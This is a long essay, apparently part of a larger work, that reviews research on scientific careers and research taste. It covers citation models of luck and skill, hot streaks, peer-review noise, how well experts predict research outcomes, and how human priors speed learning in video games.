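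A large general improvement would have been easy to see across thousands of careers. If every physicist with 50 papers received 30% more citations for each paper in the second half of her list, her most cited paper would fall in that half about 65% of the time instead of 50%, given how much luck Sinatra and colleagues estimated. But if some scientists improved while others got worse, these changes could cancel out.

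Controlling for the number of papers scientists publish may also hide some learning. The physicists with the most highly cited papers published almost three times as many papers per year later in their careers as they had at the start. This may be because they had more students and money by then. But a researcher with better taste also abandons bad projects sooner, which leaves her time to finish more good ones, so she would publish more papers without the average paper getting better.

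A supervisor often chooses the problem for a student's first paper, so the paper's citations partly reflect the supervisor's taste. If the student's judgement improves while the supervisor's help fades, her citation counts could stay flat even though she is learning.

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found that the rule failed in a sample of university faculty over the 11 years around their tenure decisions, although it held for a wider population of scientists with careers of similar length. Incentives may therefore affect when people produce their most cited work. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) replaced citations with a disruption score, which is high when later papers cite a paper more than they cite the work it built on. It found that the timing of a researcher's most disruptive paper was not entirely random, so citation counts may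 miss some changes in the kind of work that scientists do.

### Citations as skill multiplied by luck

The random timing might suggest that success in science is pure luck, but some physicists' papers are consistently cited more than others'. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which everyone's papers draw their citations from the same pool, and it didn't fit the data. They then gave each scientist *i* a fixed number, *Q*ᵢ, which multiplies the luck *p* of each paper:

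citations = *Q*ᵢ × *p*

They estimate *Q*ᵢ by averaging the natural logarithms of the citation counts, subtracting the average logarithm of luck in the whole population (0.92 for the physicists), and converting the result back from a logarithm:

*Q*ᵢ = exp(average log citations − 0.92)

This formula is meant for scientists with many papers, but three can show how it works. If a scientist's papers received 4, 10 and 25 citations, the average natural logarithm is 2.30 and her *Q* is about 4. If the third paper had received 250 citations, her mean citation count would jump from 13 to 88, but her *Q* would only rise to about 8.6. For a scientist with 30 papers, multiplying one paper's citations by ten would raise *Q* by just 8%. A high *Q* therefore requires many well-cited papers. Three physicists who each wrote about 100 papers had *Q* values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

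In this model, scientists pick projects at random from a pool that is the same for everyone. Luck is whatever remains in the citations after the model takes out a scientist's average, so someone who regularly chose better problems would have a higher *Q*. The random choice is therefore not evidence that scientists have no taste in problems. Albert-László Barabási, one of the model's creators, also linked *Q* to choosing problems in Northeastern University's *New study*, where he described it as how good a scientist is at "picking an idea and turning it into a discovery".

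If *Q* includes taste and scientists learn taste from the outcomes of their work, *Q* should rise over their careers. Sinatra and colleagues compared the first and second halves of the publication lists of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each. For 95.1% of them, the change in *Q* was no larger than random reordering of their papers could produce.

This comparison is weak evidence about any one person. With 25 papers in each half, luck alone typically makes the two estimates of *Q* differ by about 30%. If a physicist had improved by 30%, a test at the 5% significance level would detect it only about one time in six. The timing of the most cited paper is better evidence because it is measured across thousands of careers, but it is evidence only about the group.

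### How many papers it takes to recognise a good scientist

The same model shows how quickly a publication record reveals a scientist's *Q*. Sinatra and colleagues estimated that the logarithm of *Q* has a variance of 0.21 across scientists (σ²_Q), while the logarithm of luck has a variance of 0.93 across papers (σ²_p). Luck therefore accounts for 82% of the variation between single papers. It averages out over *k* papers, and the share of the remaining variation that comes from real differences in *Q* is the reliability of the record:

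reliability = *k*σ²_Q / (*k*σ²_Q + σ²_p)

The last column of the table gives the chance that a high-*Q* scientist has a better record than an average one after each has written the same number of papers. High-*Q* here means one standard deviation above average, and such a scientist's papers typically receive 58% more citations.

| Papers | Reliability | High-*Q* scientist has the better record |
|---|---|---|
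| 1 | 0.18 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 72% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 86% |
| 18 | 0.80 | 92% |
| 30 | 0.87 | 97% |
| 40 | 0.90 | 98% |

Test designers often treat a reliability of 0.8 as good, and a researcher's citation record needs 18 papers to reach it. At three papers a year, that takes six years, plus time for citations to accumulate. After the three papers of a typical doctorate, luck still accounts for most of the difference between two students' records.

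A later study, *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019), fitted the model to 28 creative fields, from film directing to zoology. Luck varied more than *Q* in all of them. It accounted for 51.7% of the total variation in theoretical computer science, the field closest to machine learning, and about 54% in physics. With these figures, a reliability of 0.8 requires only five papers, far fewer than the earlier number.

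The 2016 study counted only citations from other *Physical Review* papers, which probably made its counts noisier. Janosov and colleagues used a much broader database and rescaled the citation counts before fitting the model. Neither difference clearly explains such a large gap, so the answer for physicists could be anywhere from about five to 18 papers.

Even a reliable record shows a scientist only how she compares with other people. To improve, she has to find out which of her choices work better. Suppose she writes 30 papers, 15 on ambitious topics and 15 on safe ones, and compares the average logarithms of their citations. If ambitious topics really bring her 50% more citations, then given the 2016 estimate of luck, she will reach the right conclusion about 88% of the time. If the advantage is only 10%, she will be right about 61% of the time, which is not much better than guessing.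 Her record could help her correct a big mistake in how she chooses problems, but not learn many finer distinctions.

### Individual trends and hot streaks

Some scientists seem to improve. In *The Distribution of the Asymptotic Number of Citations to Sets of Publications*, Moreira, Zeng and Amaral (2015) divided the publications of each of 1,283 researchers at leading American universities into early, middle and late thirds. The typical number of citations per paper rose significantly for 16% of the researchers and fell for 9%. The other 75% showed no clear trend, but each third contained so few papers that many modest changes would go undetected.

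In chemistry, 26% of researchers improved and 6% declined, while in molecular biology 5% improved and 8% declined. Improvement was clearly more common than decline only in chemistry, but we would expect this in most fields if taste grew steadily with the number of outcomes a person had seen. Even in chemistry, part of the improvement could come from growth in the field, because later papers have more potential readers to cite them.

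Hutchins, Yuan and colleagues (2016), in *Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)*, compared scientists with their peers. They studied 3,089 investigators who held major research grants from the US National Institutes of Health continuously for eight years. They adjusted each paper's citations for its field and compared them with citations to other grant holders' papers from the same year. Investigators' averages in the first four years had a correlation of 0.61 with their averages in the next four. Of those who started in the top fifth, 53% stayed there.

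The correlation could be below 1 even if the investigators didn't change. If each of them had a fixed *Q*, the correlation between two periods would equal the reliability of the record from one period. Investigators published about ten papers in each period, and the physicists' variances give a reliability of 0.69 for ten papers. The observed correlation is only slightly lower, so luck could explain most of the change between periods. The comparison is rough because it applies estimates from physics to a different measure in biomedicine.

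The correlation cannot show whether the whole group improved, either. If every investigator's papers had become twice as good, each person would have kept the same rank and the correlation would still be 0.61. Adjusting for publication year would also have removed most of the gain.

One strong pattern in the order of scientists' papers is that the most cited ones tend to cluster. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied 20,040 scientists, along with artists and film directors, in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*. Each scientist's three most cited papers, taken separately, came at random points in the career, but the top two were 1.57 times as likely to be next to each other as they would be by chance. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) found similar clustering in another database.

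Liu and colleagues explain the clustering with a period in which a scientist's papers do better than usual before returning to roughly their old level. In their fitted model, 90% of scientists had at least one such hot streak, and most of those had only one. Streaks most often lasted about 3.7 years. They started at random points in a career, which is why the best paper also seems to come at random. Scientists published no more during a streak than at other times.

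If a scientist had acquired better taste, we would expect her papers to stay better. A temporary rise is more consistent with a good idea that leads to several papers and then runs out. It could also come from a useful collaborator or a briefly fashionable topic. Or she may have learned something that applied only to one set of problems.

A hot streak could also mislead the scientist who has one. She might count five successful papers from the same idea as five good decisions and become too confident about her next topic. Like experiments within one project, those papers provide overlapping evidence about her judgment.

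### Learning from setbacks

Grant competitions offer a way to test whether researchers learn more from failures than from successes, as they often say, because applicants just above and just below the cutoff have almost the same scores, but only those above it win. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2025) cites a study by Bol and colleagues of a European grant competition. Applicants who narrowly won went on to raise about twice as much money in later competitions as those who narrowly lost.

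If the rejected applicants learned something from losing, it did not make up for the advantage of having won a grant. But later funding is a poor measure of judgement, because reviewers may be impressed by an earlier grant. The rejected applicants could have become better at choosing problems and still have raised less money.

Comparing the later papers of narrow winners and losers would be more informative, but the losers can look better just because the weaker ones leave science. Suppose each group has 100 people, half of whom write papers that average 20 citations and half of whom write papers that average 10, so both groups average 15. If rejection drives 20 of the weaker losers out of science, the remaining 80 will average 16.25, about 8% more than the winners, even though none of them has learned anything.

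The same problem affects studies of people who apply repeatedly. Their scores may rise with each attempt because they are learning, or because applicants who receive encouraging reviews are more likely to try again. To separate these explanations, a study would need the score of every attempt and some measure of what happened to those who gave up.

### Success that feeds on itself

The grant study suggests that lasting differences between scientists could also come from cumulative advantage, in which early luck brings money, students and attention that make later success more likely. The *Q* model leaves this out, but its good fit to the data does not necessarily mean that cumulative advantage is unimportant.

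Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that the fit can't show this, and they start with an urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. Early black draws make later ones more likely, so any lasting difference between two urns comes from early luck. Now replace this with a second procedure, in which each urn gets a fixed probability of black, chosen at random between 0 and 1, and keeps it forever. Both procedures produce every possible sequence equally often. For example, the chance of black, black, red in the first is

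1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12.

In the second, it is the average of *q*²(1 − *q*) over all values of *q* from 0 to 1, which is also 1/12. No amount of data on the colours could show which procedure produced them.

They then construct a similar twin for the *Q* model. In the twin, all scientists start out the same. After *n* papers, the expected logarithm of the next paper's citations is

(*c* × *a* + *y*₁ + … + *y*ₙ) / (*n* + *c*),

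where *a* is the average in the population, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the logarithms of the scientist's own citation counts so far, and *c* is σ²_p divided by σ²_Q. For the physicists *c* is about 4.4. After ten papers, the scientist's own record therefore determines 10/14.4, or 69%, of what we should expect from her next paper, and the population average determines the rest.

This 69% is also the reliability of ten papers in the *Q* model. If *Q* is fixed, it measures how well ten papers reveal a difference that was always there, while in the twin it measures how strongly they create one. Citation records fit both models equally well.

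The twin model doesn't include a reason why success leads to more success. A scientist might receive more money after a well-cited paper, or she might learn from it how to write another. But that kind of learning would be odd, because scientists who had bad luck early on would get worse and the average scientist wouldn't improve. Gelastopoulos and colleagues think that both fixed differences and cumulative advantage play some part in real careers.

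Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, describes one way a scientist's success could lead to more success. He cites earlier work on repeated misprints, which suggested that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. In his simulation of 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each, talent plays no role, and people are more likely to copy a citation if its author already has many citations. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist wrote three or more of the 25 most cited papers. If citations didn't depend on who wrote a paper, this would happen in only about 0.2% of runs.

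Simkin also argues that Sinatra and colleagues miscalculated one of the predictions of their pure-luck model. After his correction, the *Q* model still fits his simulated data better, but by much less. His simulation can produce large differences between scientists, but it can't test whether those differences stay stable over a career, because all the papers appear at the same moment. He also accepts that citations aren't completely random. Winners of the Abel Prize in mathematics are far more likely than other mathematicians to be among the most cited scientists, although Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, is missing from the list of 100,000 that Simkin checked.

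Roberta Sinatra told Northeastern University that *Q* measures how other scientists perceive a scientist's work and is "not a measure of the quality of a scientist." She said it may also reflect where someone studied or worked, and even their gender.

### Why a stable record is hard to interpret

At least four explanations fit a *Q* that stays about the same throughout a career. Scientists may be born with different abilities. They may learn most of their taste before their first counted paper, through school, reading and small experiments. They may keep learning while their field gets harder at the same rate, because the easy problems run out and newcomers arrive with better training. Or they may have lasting advantages, such as a well-funded laboratory or a well-connected mentor, that have little to do with judgement.

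Only one of these explanations, that scientists keep learning while their field gets harder, is consistent with their learning a lot from the outcomes of published projects. However, changes in output or in a supervisor's help could also hide some learning.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to measure judgement directly. Scientists could judge a set of old research proposals, as in the test suggested for mentors' students, but at several points in their careers, starting before their first paper. The researchers would also need a funding lottery that gave some of these scientists better positions by chance. The table shows the results we would expect if each explanation were the only true one.

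| Explanation | Judgement of old proposals | Citations per paper after winning the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Inborn ability | Differs from the start and changes little | Little change |
| Early learning | Rises before the first papers, then levels off | Little change |
| Learning in a field that gets harder | Keeps rising throughout the career | Little change |
| Advantages of position | Has little connection with *Q* | Rise for the winners |

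The proposals would need results that never became widely known, since an older scientist might otherwise remember them. Funders and laboratories have many such proposals on file, including some for projects that failed and were never published.

Existing records could provide some evidence sooner. If taste depends on experience in a particular field, scientists who move to a distant field should do worse at first and then recover. If taste is a general inborn ability, they should do about as well as before. Reputation complicates this test, because a famous physicist who starts working on biology may get attention that an unknown one would not. Scores from reviewers who weren't told the author's name would help.

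## How well experienced researchers predict success

Asking researchers which work will succeed and then checking their answers tests research taste more directly than a citation record does. If people learn taste from a few dozen project outcomes, experienced researchers should predict success clearly better than chance. In most tests so far, they have beaten chance by only a little or not at all, though some tests were small and some gave the researchers very little information.

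### When experience produces good intuition

In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that reliable expert intuition depends on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person needs enough practice and feedback to learn them. They had expected to disagree, because Klein had studied fire commanders who chose well without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting mistakes in intuitive judgement.

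Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can detect an infection before the blood test comes back positive. Stock traders don't have valid cues to learn, because a share's price already reflects any public information that could predict how it will change. Skill is compatible with some uncertainty, since even good poker players lose hands.

Only some research decisions meet the conditions. Researchers get quick and frequent feedback on debugging, but feedback on their choice of problem is rare, late and partly a matter of luck. Kahneman and Klein call skill at only some of a job's tasks "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal in most professions. For example, auditors may judge unpaid invoices well but miss signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that lists physicists and mathematicians among the professionals with real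 expertise, but this doesn't show whether physicists are good at choosing problems or only at solving them.

Practice doesn't always give researchers good intuition, even for routine decisions. In a 1971 study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, expert methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, chose poor sample sizes when they relied on intuition. Researchers choose sample sizes often, but they may never find out that an experiment was too small.

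Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who thought he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and infected them because he didn't wash his hands. Similarly, a professor who gives her favourite idea to her best student may see it succeed for reasons that have little to do with the idea. Confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman was convinced he could tell which candidates would make good officers, even after statistics showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

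### Choosing between two described ideas

Wen and colleagues tested whether 25 researchers could predict results from a description alone. Each question described a research goal, such as getting past a language model's safety training, and two methods of reaching it. The researchers chose the method they thought had done better on most of the benchmarks in a published paper. The test had 45 pairs of methods from five topics in natural language processing. Five researchers with a background in the topic judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on each answer.

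The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. Wen and colleagues also picked the best performer on each topic, and these five people together scored 60.0%. A computer system scored 64.4%. It combined a tool that finds and summarises relevant papers with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which Wen and colleagues had trained further on 6,000 older pairs.

With 45 pairs, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 45) = 0.146,

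or about 15 percentage points either way. The majority's true accuracy on such questions could therefore be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. That rules out strong skill, such as being right three times in four, but leaves room for a modest ability that would be worth having. The experts may also be no worse than the system. Only seven pairs separate them, and two equally accurate judges working independently would differ by at least that much about one time in seven.

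The 60% is even weaker evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues chose the best performers using the same pairs they scored them on. Each topic had nine pairs on average. If five people toss a coin for each of nine pairs, the luckiest will get 69% right on average. The experts' answers weren't fully independent, which would lower this figure somewhat, but 60% is no better than we should expect from luck.

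The experts shared some opinions. On average, 75% of the answers matched the majority's choice, compared with the 69% expected if five people guessed. But the majority was right no more often than chance. Wen and colleagues report that people were often misled by mathematically complex methods that turned out not to work.

Rejecting hopeless ideas is part of what researchers do, but the test barely measures this skill because published comparisons rarely include such ideas. Wen and colleagues also describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset.

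The system's other results help show which of Kahneman and Klein's conditions was missing. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, which also covers fields such as computer vision and robotics, it scored 77%, with a margin of error of two points. So the descriptions must contain some valid cues, and the experts may have missed them because they had never studied thousands of pairs with the answers attached. But some of the cues could be specific to published papers, whose authors usually want their new method to win. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas, which other researchers had spent about 100 hours each carrying out. It got 21 right, or 64%, but with so few pairs the margin of error is 17 points.

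Before the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 51%, which Wen and colleagues consider no better than guessing. But they asked about each pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and counted the model as wrong if its answers differed. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25% under that rule, so GPT-4.1 may have been doing better than guessing.

### Agreement among safety researchers

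For many research proposals, no benchmark can settle which is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied 135 proposals for AI safety research written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

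Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, a researcher from the other pair agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, agreement was 49% overall but 68% when the first researcher was strongly confident. Before the discussions, agreement with strongly confident preferences was only 59%. The 68% comes from about 60 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 12 points.

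Baig and colleagues built their final test from pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. Other researchers had a preference on 85 of them, and agreed with the preferred answer 77% of the time. One researcher supplied about 40% of the preferred answers. The 77% applies to unusually clear cases, such as a choice between proposals that the same researcher scored 4 and 2. The filter removed closer choices, such as those a researcher faces when choosing among five decent ideas.

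The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred answer 60% of the time, barely above the range that guessing could produce on 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues also showed the models examples of the researchers' other preferences, but this didn't reliably help. When they added examples to the scoring instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 48% to 54%, but Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. In their written reasons, models often relied on simple patterns in a particular researcher's preferences, such as a dislike of synthetic data.

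All of these figures measure agreement, not correctness, because Baig and colleagues didn't carry out the proposals. If two researchers are each right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

Agreement of 53% would then mean that each researcher is right 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% would mean 87%. So researchers who seem to disagree almost at random could still have some skill. But people who work in the same small field probably make some of the same mistakes. If they all favour a fashionable technique, they could agree on 77% of pairs and still be right about only half of those pairs.

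Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility, and in 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. An experiment could settle whether a technique works in new situations, but not how much weight to give novelty.

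Researchers' verdicts could be useful for training a model even if they are inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality test scores and fitted a simple formula to each clinician's answers. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on, because it applied the same rule every time. A model trained on a researcher's verdicts might likewise be more accurate than she is, provided her consistent preferences are sound.

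### Authors ranking their own papers

Authors seem to be better at predicting the success of their own finished papers. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked authors with several submissions to ICML 2023, a leading machine learning conference, to rank them by quality. They asked just after the submission deadline, before any reviews had come back, and 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 papers. Among the 1,527 papers with usable citation records, those that authors ranked highest received an average of 20 citations over 16 months, twice as many as those they ranked lowest.

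The table compares the authors' rankings with the final review scores. Each figure is the average number of citations for an author's top or bottom paper by one of these two measures.

| Measure | Accepted, top | Accepted, bottom | Rejected, top | Rejected, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Final review score | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

The citation gaps were statistically significant for the authors' rankings but not for the review scores. For accepted papers, however, the comparison depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first among their submissions, but reviewers scored it lowest. Averaged over 280 authors, it adds about 3.5 citations to both the average for authors' favourites and the average for the papers reviewers scored lowest. Without it, the gap would be about 10 citations for the authors' rankings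 and 11 for the review scores. The authors' advantage is more convincing for rejected papers, where no single paper has this effect.

A two-to-one difference in average citations overstates how often authors are right. The median accepted paper that its author ranked first received eight citations, and the median accepted paper ranked last received six. The spread of the counts suggests, as a rough estimate, that an author's top-ranked paper gets more citations than her bottom-ranked one 55% to 60% of the time. The averages differ so much because a few papers get most of the citations, and authors rank those papers first more often than last. About 4% of papers ranked first received more than 100 citations, roughly three times the share among papers ranked last.

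Authors can also make their predictions come true by helping their favourite papers succeed. Su and colleagues looked for signs of this. On average, favourites had appeared online only four days earlier than the other papers, and they still had more citations when self-citations were excluded. They were also ahead in the two months after the conference began, which was too soon for promotion there to have had much effect. But authors had posted more than half of the papers online before they saw any reviews, so they could have been promoting their favourites for months by then.

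These authors had also already seen the results of all their experiments. Their rankings show that they can recognise good work once they have done it, but not that they could have chosen the right project a year earlier.

Authors are much worse at judging how others will receive a paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey at NeurIPS 2021, another leading conference, where authors' median estimate of a paper's chance of acceptance was about 70%, while the conference accepted about 26%. When coauthors ranked the same papers, they disagreed about a third of the time.

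### Reviewers and grant panels

Reviewers also judge finished work, but they know less than the author about how it came about. As organisers of NeurIPS 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues had two committees independently review the same papers. The table shows the decisions on 882 of them, counting papers as rejected if their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews.

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
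|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes a smaller experiment at the same conference in 2014, in which the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses reviews from another conference, ICLR, to simulate pairs of committees, and the simulated disagreement for 2021 is close to the 23% at NeurIPS.

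Committees disagreed most about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the shared papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

This noise limits what a researcher can learn from acceptance and rejection. Based on the counts in the table, one committee's decision carries about 0.08 bits of information about the other's, roughly as much as a signal that is right two-thirds of the time. Thirty such decisions would give her only 2.3 bits about what reviewers as a group want. She may learn more from the written comments.

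Committees could agree more without making better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They therefore compared review scores from 2014 with citations seven years later. For 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) reports that the correlation was 0.22 for rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers could identify poor papers but not the best ones.

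*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* suggests another likely reason for the low correlation among accepted papers: their scores were all fairly high. A measure that works across a whole population usually looks weaker within a narrow band of it.

The same effect may explain an apparent conflict between two studies of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Li and Agha analysed more than 130,000 funded grants and found that better review scores consistently went with more publications and citations, according to *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016). Fang and colleagues reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, where most funding decisions now fall. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. When they compared a grant above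 the median for citations with one below it, the more cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

Both results could be right. If scores correlated at 0.2 with later citations across all applications, the correlation within the best-scoring fifth would be about 0.09, which corresponds to 1% of the variation. Panels could then have some ability to tell strong applications from weak ones but almost none to rank the strong ones. Both studies cover only funded grants, so we can't tell from them how the rejected applications would have done.

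### What the judges knew

We can compare these results by converting them to the chance of picking the better of two items. For the NeurIPS reviewers, the conversion assumes that scores and the logarithms of citation counts follow a bell curve.

| Judges | What they compared | How often they were right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts (Wen and colleagues) | Two described ideas | 49% |
| Safety researchers (Baig and colleagues) | Two written proposals | Unknown, since only agreement was measured |
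| Grant panels (Fang and colleagues) | Applications with good scores | 54% |
| NeurIPS reviewers (Cortes and Lawrence) | Finished papers | 52% if accepted, 57% if rejected |
| Authors (Su and colleagues) | Their own best and worst papers | Roughly 55% to 60% |

Citations and benchmark results are different standards, so small differences between the rows mean little. The authors knew the most about the work and predicted at least as well as anyone else, although they had the easiest comparison. No group came close to the accuracy Kahneman and Klein would expect from a nurse or a chess master.

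None of these studies tested judgement during a project, when researchers use their taste most. A researcher can try an idea for two weeks and drop it if the early results look bad, so she rarely has to choose between two descriptions and commit to one for a year.

Suppose one in five of a researcher's ideas is good and she can't tell which in advance. A quick experiment gives encouraging results for 80% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones. If she continues only with ideas that pass, 40% of those will be good. If she then keeps only the ideas that also pass a second, independent experiment of the same quality, 64% will be good. Someone who saw only her finished projects would think she had excellent taste in problems, even though she couldn't predict which ideas would work. She would still need to design the experiments well and read the results correctly, but she can practise both every week.

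This would explain how successful researchers can still do badly on the pairs that Wen and colleagues chose. It would also mean that researchers learn less from the few dozen outcomes than the argument from human researchers requires, because much of their apparent foresight would come from testing ideas early. This is consistent with Dunbar's observations of biologists whose predictions were often wrong even though their laboratories were leaders in the field.

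### Comparing novices with veterans

Even a good score on one of these tests wouldn't show that the researchers learned their judgement from experience, because they might have done equally well as students. To show learning, a study has to compare people with different amounts of experience, or test the same people more than once.

Kahneman and Klein discuss only one such comparison, Philip Tetlock's study of long-term forecasts of political and economic events. Tetlock found that highly educated, experienced experts were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment, since they think history is too complex for anyone to forecast that far ahead. The success of the system trained on 6,000 pairs suggests that research results are easier to predict, at least when the question is which of two methods will do better on a benchmark.

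None of the studies of researchers reports accuracy by experience, though several included people at very different career stages. Wen and colleagues tested too few people for such a comparison. A study needs about 390 independent answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between novices who are right 50% of the time and veterans who are right 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues collected 222 answers in total, and many of those were about the same pairs.

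Su and colleagues could use their existing data to check whether authors with long publication records rank their own papers more accurately than first-year students do. Even if they do, the reason might be that people who rank papers less accurately are more likely to leave research. Su and colleagues could avoid this problem by testing the same students every year, including those who leave.

Replication forecasts would work well in such a test. Researchers would read a published study and predict whether another team would get the same result. The answer wouldn't depend on reviewers' tastes or on how the paper was promoted, and both students and professors could make their forecasts before the second team began. The questions should cover topics on which each person has finished projects and related topics they have only read about. If the students improved equally on both, their improvement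 probably didn't come from the outcomes of their own projects.

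## What people know before they start research

If a first-year student could predict which studies would replicate, she must have gained that ability before she finished any project of her own. It could have come from evolution, from childhood and schooling, or from reading in her field. The source matters for AI because pretraining can replace some of these more easily than others.

Reading is the easiest part for a model to replace, since pretraining includes far more text than any student could read. Text covers only part of schooling, since students also attempt problems and teachers correct their work. Childhood teaches people how objects move and what other people want, which a model trained on text learns only from descriptions. Lacking that direct experience may matter little for research done on computers.

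Evolution is the hardest to replace, because it shaped both how the brain learns and any knowledge people are born with. But pretraining may produce a partial substitute. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that a leading language model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. Training the model takes a huge amount of data, but it can then adapt quickly, at least while the example is in its context.

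### A game without familiar meanings

People in learning experiments usually already know a great deal. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much that knowledge helps by making parts of it useless in different versions of a game. The player's character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, picks up a key and opens a door. Nobody told the players the goal, and the only reward came at the end. A different group of 120 people played each version.

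| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
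| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual clues about objects removed | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. But general expectations helped even more than knowing what keys are for, since players lost the most time when they couldn't tell which parts of the screen were objects, or couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike. The average of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty of the last version, because many players gave up and nobody could play longer than 30 minutes.

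Dubey and colleagues note that infants seem to acquire these expectations in order of their importance in the game. Babies have a basic notion of objects by two months and group similar things by three to five months, but they don't recognise individual objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months. The most useful expectations therefore come from evolution or very early childhood, though we can't tell which from the order.

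The full game was too hard for the reinforcement learning systems of the time, so Dubey and colleagues compared people and machines on a smaller one. People needed about 3,000 actions to finish it, or 6,500 when its pictures no longer had familiar meanings. A system with a curiosity reward needed about 4 million actions for either version. It had no prior knowledge of objects such as ladders, so it did no worse when they no longer looked like ladders. In further tests, only removing visual similarity slowed it down, probably because its type of neural network has a built-in bias toward similarity.

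These results show that priors help people a lot, but not that priors explain the whole difference between people and machines. Even with the redrawn pictures, people needed about 600 times fewer actions than the machine. If removing every visual clue slowed them elevenfold, as it did in the larger game, they would still need about 120 times fewer actions. The players still knew about gravity, arrow keys and the fact that games have goals, so the remaining gap could come from those priors or from a better way of learning.

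A strong prior can also hurt. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and assumed that the princess was the goal. They went straight to her, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### How quickly people learn Atari games

In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues gave people 15 minutes with one of four Atari games they had never played. In three of the games, people reached the score of a professional tester who had practised for two hours. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, because it uses each person's best score so far but the tester's average. In all four games, people took a few minutes to beat the score that a leading machine learning system had reached after 115 hours of play.

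The same study looked more closely at Frostbite, a game of jumping between ice floes. New players averaged 356 points on their first attempt. Those who had read the instruction manual averaged 1,848, and those who had watched someone else play for less than 90 seconds averaged 1,144. Reading and watching can therefore replace some trial and error. Instructions can help machines too. *Playing Atari Ball Games with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, 2019) used game instructions to divide Tennis and Pong into smaller tasks, and reported much faster learning.

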